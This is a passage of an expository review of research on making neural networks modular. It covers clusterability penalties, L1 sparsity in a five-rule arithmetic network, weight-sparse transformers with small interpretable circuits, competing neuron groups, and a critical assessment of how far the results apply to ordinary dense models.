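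After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. Accuracy did not fall. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks, where Filan and colleagues used a milder factor of 0.8. After pruning, none of those networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

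The tags are random, so the initial groups cannot reflect subtasks. Training may later give the groups distinct functions, but the n-cut would stay low even if it did not. The result also shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in clusterability, so the task alone does not determine how modular the weight graph becomes.

Golechha and colleagues (2025) tested a related penalty that concentrates weights inside chosen groups. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, the penalty made layers modular but did not reliably make the groups more specialized than those in ordinary networks.

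### Sparse weights and selective parts

A penalty on weights can increase functional specialization even if it says nothing about groups. Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested this in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* by training one network on five rules at once:

- a + b
- ab
- a²
- b²
- a(a + b)

The inputs *a* and *b* are seven-digit binary numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate block of seven outputs for each rule. Its hidden layers have no predefined parts.

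After training, Shi and colleagues set each of the 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time, and measured the average squared change in each rule's outputs. For each rule, they then selected the top quarter of the weights in every layer, leaving out weights with almost no effect.

Their selectivity score, *M*, measures whether an important weight affects one rule or several. If p_r is the share of a weight's influence that falls on rule *r*, counting only the rules for which the weight was selected, its score is

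z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, one that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. *M* is the average score over all selected weights, with more influential weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median *M* at the end of training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With a strong L1 penalty, it reached 0.883 in the weights leading into the third layer. Most of this selectivity developed in the first fifth of training, by the end of which *M* was 0.516, but *M* continued to rise until training ended. The first layer remained much less selective. Doubling the penalty gave almost the same final score in the third layer, 0.874. Each condition included 30 training runs, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a few unusual seeds.

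An L2 penalty left larger and less selective parts than an L1 penalty, and these parts preserved their own rules less well. The L2 penalty's pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights, which an L1 penalty can remove because its pull stays constant.

Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features useful for several rules, while later layers hold features that are easier to separate. For the third layer, the connections to the outputs are a simpler explanation. A weight leading into that layer can affect a rule only through its neuron's connections to the outputs, so if the penalty leaves each neuron connected to one output block, every weight leading into the layer will score 1. The neurons are then specialized, but this doesn't show that each rule has a separate path through the whole network.

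The masks also separate the rules partly by construction. A weight leading to the multiplication outputs cannot affect the addition outputs, so the addition mask always removes it. The addition subnetwork is therefore guaranteed to multiply poorly. The informative finding is that each subnetwork preserves its own rule even though the L1 penalty makes it much smaller. Similar results for logical rules, pairs of digit images and a small transformer suggest that this finding is not limited to one arithmetic task.

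### Recombining parts without retraining

Shi and colleagues then used the subnetworks to compute a(a + b) in two ways. In the first, the addition subnetwork computed a + b, and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by *a*. In the second, separate subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added the results. They kept the masks and weights fixed and converted each intermediate output into binary digits before using it as the next input.

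With the two strongest penalties, both routes were at least as accurate as the full network on a(a + b). Here, one part uses another's output, unlike in the image classifiers that researchers combined side by side.

However, the experimenters specified the order of operations and passed the results between the parts. They could do the same with the intact network by taking its answer for *a* + *b* and giving it back with *a* as a multiplication problem. The success therefore shows that the masks preserved usable operations, but not that the network computes *a*(*a* + *b*) by chaining them. Recombination also worked without a penalty, so sparsity wasn't necessary for combining the parts, although it made them smaller.

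### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a much stronger constraint to language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. They started with a dense model, kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

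Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks that each require a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few parts of the model as possible while achieving a chosen loss. The mask can remove individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read from and write to the residual stream. It replaces each removed activation with its average over the training data.

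On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between the selected parts) as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Some of this reduction follows directly from the sparsity constraint, because a dense model has almost every possible edge between the selected parts. The number of neurons used for the task may not fall by the same factor.

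The quotation-mark circuit has only nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks when the rest of the model was fixed at average values. They were also necessary, because removing them from the full model severely harmed performance.

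Small circuits can still overlap, so Gao and colleagues would need a double dissociation to show that two tasks have separate modules. They acknowledge that some concepts remain spread across several neurons that also have other functions, especially in more complex tasks.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider the method unlikely ever to produce frontier models.

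### Competition between groups of neurons

Competition can produce specialization without permanently removing weights. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest total activation stays on. The method resembles the competing experts of Jacobs and Jordan, but it doesn't use a separate network to choose the group.

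The training loss includes two additional terms, neither of which uses the class labels. One rewards a clear winner among the groups for each image, and the other rewards equal use of the groups across many images. Without the second term, a group that starts slightly ahead could win more images, learn more from them and eventually dominate.

A network with four competing groups was 57.8 per cent accurate on photographs from 100 classes, compared with 58.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun measured how much information the winning group gives about the class. This was 0.649 nats, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network and a maximum of ln 4 = 1.386. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, had the same winning group about three times as often as expected by chance.

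The removal tests support a more limited claim. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then removed each group. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, for the last two hidden layers. The clusterability penalty is the kind Golechha and colleagues studied.

| Training and layer | Group's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
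| Competition, second layer | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clusterability penalty, second layer | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clusterability penalty, third layer | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |

In the second layer, competition made the winning group far more informative about the class but hardly changed how selective the damage was when that group was removed. The effect was clearer in the third layer. The clusterability penalty produced an even larger difference in the second layer, but its groups divided the classes very unevenly.

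The effect of competition also depends on the layer. Competition reduced accuracy when Rossigneux and Haroun applied it to the first of the three layers, but not when they applied it to either of the later two. This fits what Shi and colleagues found with sparse weights, where early computation stays shared and specialization develops closer to the output.

Training with all groups active still produced groups associated with particular classes, but these groups did not work reliably alone. Groups can work alone only if they are trained with the others switched off.

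### Depth and the pattern of connections

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that a network also needs a suitable depth and the right connections. Each of their networks draws one picture, such as a skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The pictures come from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. The original Picbreeder networks were sparse and often had neurons with recognizable roles.

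Do and colleagues trained ordinary networks to draw the same pictures and then pruned them. When two neurons in a layer produced almost the same pattern, they removed one at random and kept training the rest. For one picture, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed this check.

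Networks pruned with three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures, even though they kept the same number of weights. Removing near-duplicates gave positive scores, which suggests that which connections are kept matters, as well as how many. Do and colleagues also varied the depth by up to three layers in either direction. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell rapidly on both sides of the peak.

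The score measures compositionality only indirectly. A weight passes if changing it leaves a recognizable skull, whether the weight controls one meaningful feature or has almost no effect. A high score can therefore simply mean that the drawing is robust to weight changes. Testing whether one part of the network controls the jaw and another the eyes would give better evidence of separable parts. The results also come from small networks that each draw a single image, so the best depths may not apply to other architectures or tasks.

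### What this says about ordinary dense networks

These methods can make networks modular, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. But each method adds a pressure that ordinary training lacks, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces the same modules. In the five-rule network, removing the penalty made the weights much less selective.

Single weights also differ between sparse and dense transformers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". The rule counted only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied repaired most of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired little.

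In two sparse models, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent, because those two models have the same architecture and training text. Some of the gap may reflect measurement, because single weights in dense models usually have effects too small to test easily. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed, so sparsity doesn't make every weight understandable.

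A sparse model can suggest how a dense one works. Gao and colleagues found a circuit in a sparse model that counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same averaging method, although long lists could cause the same mistake for other reasons.

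Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with a dense model, using "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed a sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on the choice between a colon and a new line.

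This is evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a form the sparse model can help locate. It doesn't show that the dense model has a separate part for closing strings, especially since Gao and colleagues chose the two signals by hand and trained the sparse models to match the dense one. A stronger test would translate the whole circuit, remove the corresponding directions from the dense model, and check whether the model can no longer close strings correctly but can still perform other tasks.
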